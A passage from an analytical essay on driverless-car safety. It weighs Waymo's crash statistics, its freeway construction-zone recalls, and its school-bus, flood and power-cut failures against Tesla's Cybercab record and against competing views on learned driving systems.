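Both comparisons also leave out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. According to Quartz (2026), analysts see it as a limit that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Teoh and colleagues warn against applying their result to new places or to other companies. Waymo's record combines the miles of many software versions, so it doesn't describe a single model.

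Some of the reduction in injuries comes from having fewer people in the cars. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81% damaged only property, compared with 55% of those with passengers. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%. This is a good answer, but we still don't know exactly how much of the reduction in injuries is due to empty seats.

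David Harkey, the institute's president, accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), he criticizes the federal data as too poor to monitor a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not the miles their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors do not, so outsiders cannot calculate the competitors' crash rates.

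In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), Koopman argues that a lower overall rate of harm is not enough if the car drives negligently in some situations or shifts risk onto people who were safer before, such as pedestrians. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 93% fewer crashes than expected, which addresses part of his objection. But the company's figures don't separate out smaller groups, such as road workers or children getting off a bus.

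### Which crashes remain

Most of Waymo's remaining crashes are not unusual, although one might expect them to be if a good model's errors lie largely in rare situations. The largest group of injury crashes is the 88 rear-end collisions, where Waymo's advantage is also smallest, at 48%. In the insurers' study, driverless Waymo cars hit the car in front in two rear-end collisions and were hit from behind in 13. The Waymo car was standing still in 28 of the study's 64 crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo car the main contributor in five crashes and possibly in five more.

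So crash counts are a poor record of a model's errors, because they mostly reflect what other drivers did. They also show where human drivers are weak. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 404, and two single-vehicle crashes instead of 72. Driverless cars avoid the many such crashes caused by drinking, texting or speeding, and they don't need to handle unusual situations well to do so. The standard set by the average driver is therefore easier to meet than a reader would expect from the ten nines in Vance's essay.

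A rested, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own simulations, and they cover only crashes that human drivers had.

### Freeway construction zones

Recalls and investigations are a better way to find the model's own errors. A driverless car recall is usually a software update that the company has to report to NHTSA.

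Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025. By the following spring, its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports. In May 2026 Waymo paused freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, its cars returned to freeways in July.

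The problem came back, and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) counts 11 cars that entered closed freeway lanes after 1 October. On 5 November, three drove into a closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, an Associated Press report in The Straits Times. Infobae dates three of the 11 entries to 9 November, three days after Waymo restricted its freeway driving to avoid closures. It is unclear whether these are the Burlingame cars with a different date.

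On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless cars there an "imminent hazard". The department said the latest incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway service nationwide and recalled about 4,500 cars. On 20 November it was still working on a remedy.

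Roadworks are common, but this still fits Koopman's definition of an edge case if the training data contained too few freeway closures. It also looks like distribution shift, since Waymo had moved its cars to a new kind of road. Infobae suggests another cause. The cars rely on detailed maps made in advance, but during a closure the road no longer matches the map and is marked only by cones that workers may have moved. The cars could therefore have relied on an outdated map, failed to detect the cones or misinterpreted them.

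Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these entries, so they don't appear in its injury figures, but they could still matter a great deal. Eleven entries in 40 days is about 100 a year. Seeing no collisions in eleven entries is statistically compatible with a collision in up to a quarter of entries. If one entry in 100 killed a road worker, which is only a guess, this fault would cause about one death a year. At its pace in spring 2026, Waymo's fleet drives some 200 million miles a year, and American drivers cause about 2.2 deaths over that distance. This fault alone would then account for nearly half the deaths the fleet could cause while still matching human drivers.

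### School buses, floods and a power cut

Fixing the school bus fault also proved difficult. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 cars to check whether the software update of late 2025 had worked. Most of the recorded violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says its cars have improved significantly and have received no citations since March. That would mean it fixed the fault about four months later than it first thought. But the lack of citations doesn't prove the fault is fixed, because violations can go unrecorded and schools are closed for much of the summer.

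In May 2026 Waymo paused service in parts of Texas and Georgia because its cars were driving into flooded streets. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the company also recalled more than 3,000 cars for driving into standing water. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, an article on a news aggregator, says that one car in San Antonio detected that the water might be too deep, but only slowed down and drove in. If this is accurate, the car's perception worked but its decision was wrong. Head Topics adds that Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service areas while it worked on a fix, which makes the cars safer but doesn't improve how they respond to water.

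During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights and blocked streets. Head Topics reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 of them, and that one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes. A few human drivers would also have handled the dark lights badly, but they would not all have made the same mistake. Cars that run the same program can all make the same mistake at once, which makes this a common-cause failure. The cars also created a hazard by stopping, which is what a driverless car normally does when it is unsure.

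One of Waymo's two November recalls concerned police directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer from view. A person would probably have remembered that the officer was there. Waymo finished installing the update for this recall on 6 November.

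A single rare event can end a driverless car programme. In October 2023 a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car dragged her and probably injured her further. Cruise stopped driverless operation that month and later shut down its robotaxi programme.

These cases support the premise about rare situations better than the crash statistics do. Two of the failures, at school buses and freeway closures, recurred after updates meant to prevent them, although the updates may have made them rarer.

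### Tesla's record

Tesla's robotaxis would be a useful comparison, because the company relies on cameras and end-to-end learning. It has run Model Y taxis without a supervisor in Dallas since April 2026. In September it began offering rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, and it expanded them to Dallas on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

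On the day of the launch in Austin, NHTSA, the road safety agency, opened an audit of how Tesla certified that the Cybercab, which lacks normal controls, meets federal vehicle standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). Some news reports described the audit as an investigation of the car, but it is not evidence about how well the Cybercab drives.

The only crash figures come from Tesla's reports to NHTSA, summarised by the Vietnamese news site Soha in *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026). Cybercabs had eight crashes in their first two months of service. Four involved driverless taxis in Austin, all at under 5 miles per hour and without injuries. The other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a supervising driver, one travelling at 53 miles per hour on a Philadelphia freeway. Tesla redacted the descriptions of those four, so outsiders can't tell what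 went wrong.

The significance of four driverless crashes depends on how far the taxis drove. The rate would be 20 crashes per million miles if they had driven 200,000 miles, but only one if they had driven four million. Comparing either rate with the insurers' figure of 1.28 for Waymo would also require excluding crashes that no ordinary driver would report, which might be all four, since they happened at under 5 miles per hour.

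Tesla publishes figures in which cars using its driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), travel several times as far between major collisions as the average American car. These figures measure the software and the driver together. If the software steers towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel in time, the drive counts as a success. Teslas are also newer than the average car, and drivers may switch the system off where driving is hardest. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million Teslas, after reports that the system had run red lights and entered the wrong lane.

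### What does the driving

Waymo's record belongs to a whole system, and supervised learning is only one of the things that make it work.

| Part of Waymo's system | What it contributes | Does it depend on supervised learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception networks | Find road users, lights and signs | Yes |
| Planning networks | Propose paths | Largely, though its researchers have also used reinforcement learning |
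| Lidar and radar | Measure distance, even in the dark | No, but networks interpret the signals |
| Detailed maps | Tell the car in advance where lanes and lights are | Partly |
| Safety layer | Rejects paths that break physical limits or traffic law | Much less than the planner |
| Simulation | Supplies practice and tests | Partly, where learned models generate the scenes |
| Limited service area | Excludes heavy snow, many flood-prone roads and, for now, freeways | No |
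| Remote staff | Advise the car when it is unsure | No |

The public crash data can't show how much each part of Waymo's system contributes, because all of them were in use on nearly every mile. If Waymo removed the lidar or the maps, the crash rate might barely change or might rise tenfold. The data do show that learned perception can be good enough inside such a system. Neither a checker nor a map can detect a child who has just stepped off the kerb, so a network has to do it reliably, using several sensors.

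Waymo's choice of service area changes the task. By leaving out a kind of road, Waymo removes all the hazards that occur only there, including those nobody has discovered. When it added freeways, it took on new hazards, and it had to pause within six months. The low crash rate therefore reflects both the car's skill and Waymo's choice of where to use it.

### Remote assistance in practice

According to Waymo, a car in an uncommon or difficult situation can request more information about its surroundings from a human agent, but the car still does the driving. Waymo says this is partly why it has been able to expand safely, and that an outside audit found its programme in line with industry practice.

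Such advice would probably do little to prevent the freeway failures. A car approaching a row of cones at 65 miles per hour covers about 95 feet every second, and a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one may not send a request for help.

Remote agents also make mistakes. Head Topics reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car correctly stopped behind a school bus, then drove on because a remote agent wrongly confirmed that no children were there. Other drivers were also failing to stop, which may have misled the agent.

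How much the staff contribute depends on how often the cars ask them for help. Waymo's fleet drove about four million miles a week in spring 2026. If a car asked for help once every 100 miles, staff would answer 40,000 requests a week, and the system would depend heavily on them. At one request per 10,000 miles, they would answer 400, and the software would handle nearly everything. The federal crash reports don't help settle this. Teoh and colleagues complain that the database doesn't even distinguish between a remote worker who advises a car and one who steers it.

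### Three readings of the record

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, has argued for years that neural networks do well on inputs similar to their training data and badly on outliers, often using driverless cars as an example. Karpathy said in his October 2025 interview that self-driving was far from finished, that deployments were still small and costly, and that companies had partly moved the human driver to a remote centre, out of sight.

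The failures around school buses, floods and road closures are what we would expect if Marcus's argument is right. The objection that driverless cars operate only on a small scale is weaker than it was, since Waymo now drives about 50 million miles in three months. If the standard is the average driver, and deaths follow the same pattern as serious injuries, the crash record also refutes any claim that outliers make driverless cars too dangerous for city streets. Sceptics can still say that Waymo avoided many of the outliers by choosing where to drive.

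Tesla and Wayve, a London company, are more optimistic about learning. They think hand-built parts limit a driving system, because engineers have to maintain detailed maps for every city, and the interfaces between separate modules can discard information the planner needs. They think one network that learns from enough varied driving should handle new cities and situations without those parts. Karpathy is closer to this view than his doubts suggest, because he considers Tesla's approach easier to scale than Waymo's.

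Tesla's service in Austin and Dallas shows that a car can carry passengers without lidar and without anyone at the controls, but not how safely it can do so. If Tesla's cars matched Waymo's crash rate over tens of millions of driverless miles, the case for extra structure would be much weaker. Even that would not prove supervised learning is enough, since Tesla's engineers have said they also use reinforcement learning and simulation.

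Waymo and Mobileye argue that a learned driving system needs structure around it, such as different kinds of sensor, explicit rules and separate checks. Their strongest evidence is that Waymo's system has the best published safety record. This evidence is indirect, because Waymo also has more driverless experience than its rivals and chooses its roads carefully. The freeway closures suggest that structure also has drawbacks. If outdated maps caused some of the entries, a car that relied less on maps might have avoided them.

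Waymo and Tesla disagree less than the slogans suggest. Both use large neural networks for most of the work, and both limit where their taxis drive. They differ on how much to add around the network and whether those additions will still be needed as the network improves.

Austin would be a good place to compare Waymo and Tesla, because both run driverless taxis there. Waymo had reported 21 million miles of driving in the city by June 2026. If Tesla published its mileage, the insurers' researchers could apply the same method to both fleets, adjusting for where and when each one drives. The result would show which system is safer in Austin, but not whether the difference comes from the lidar, the maps or the way the networks learn.
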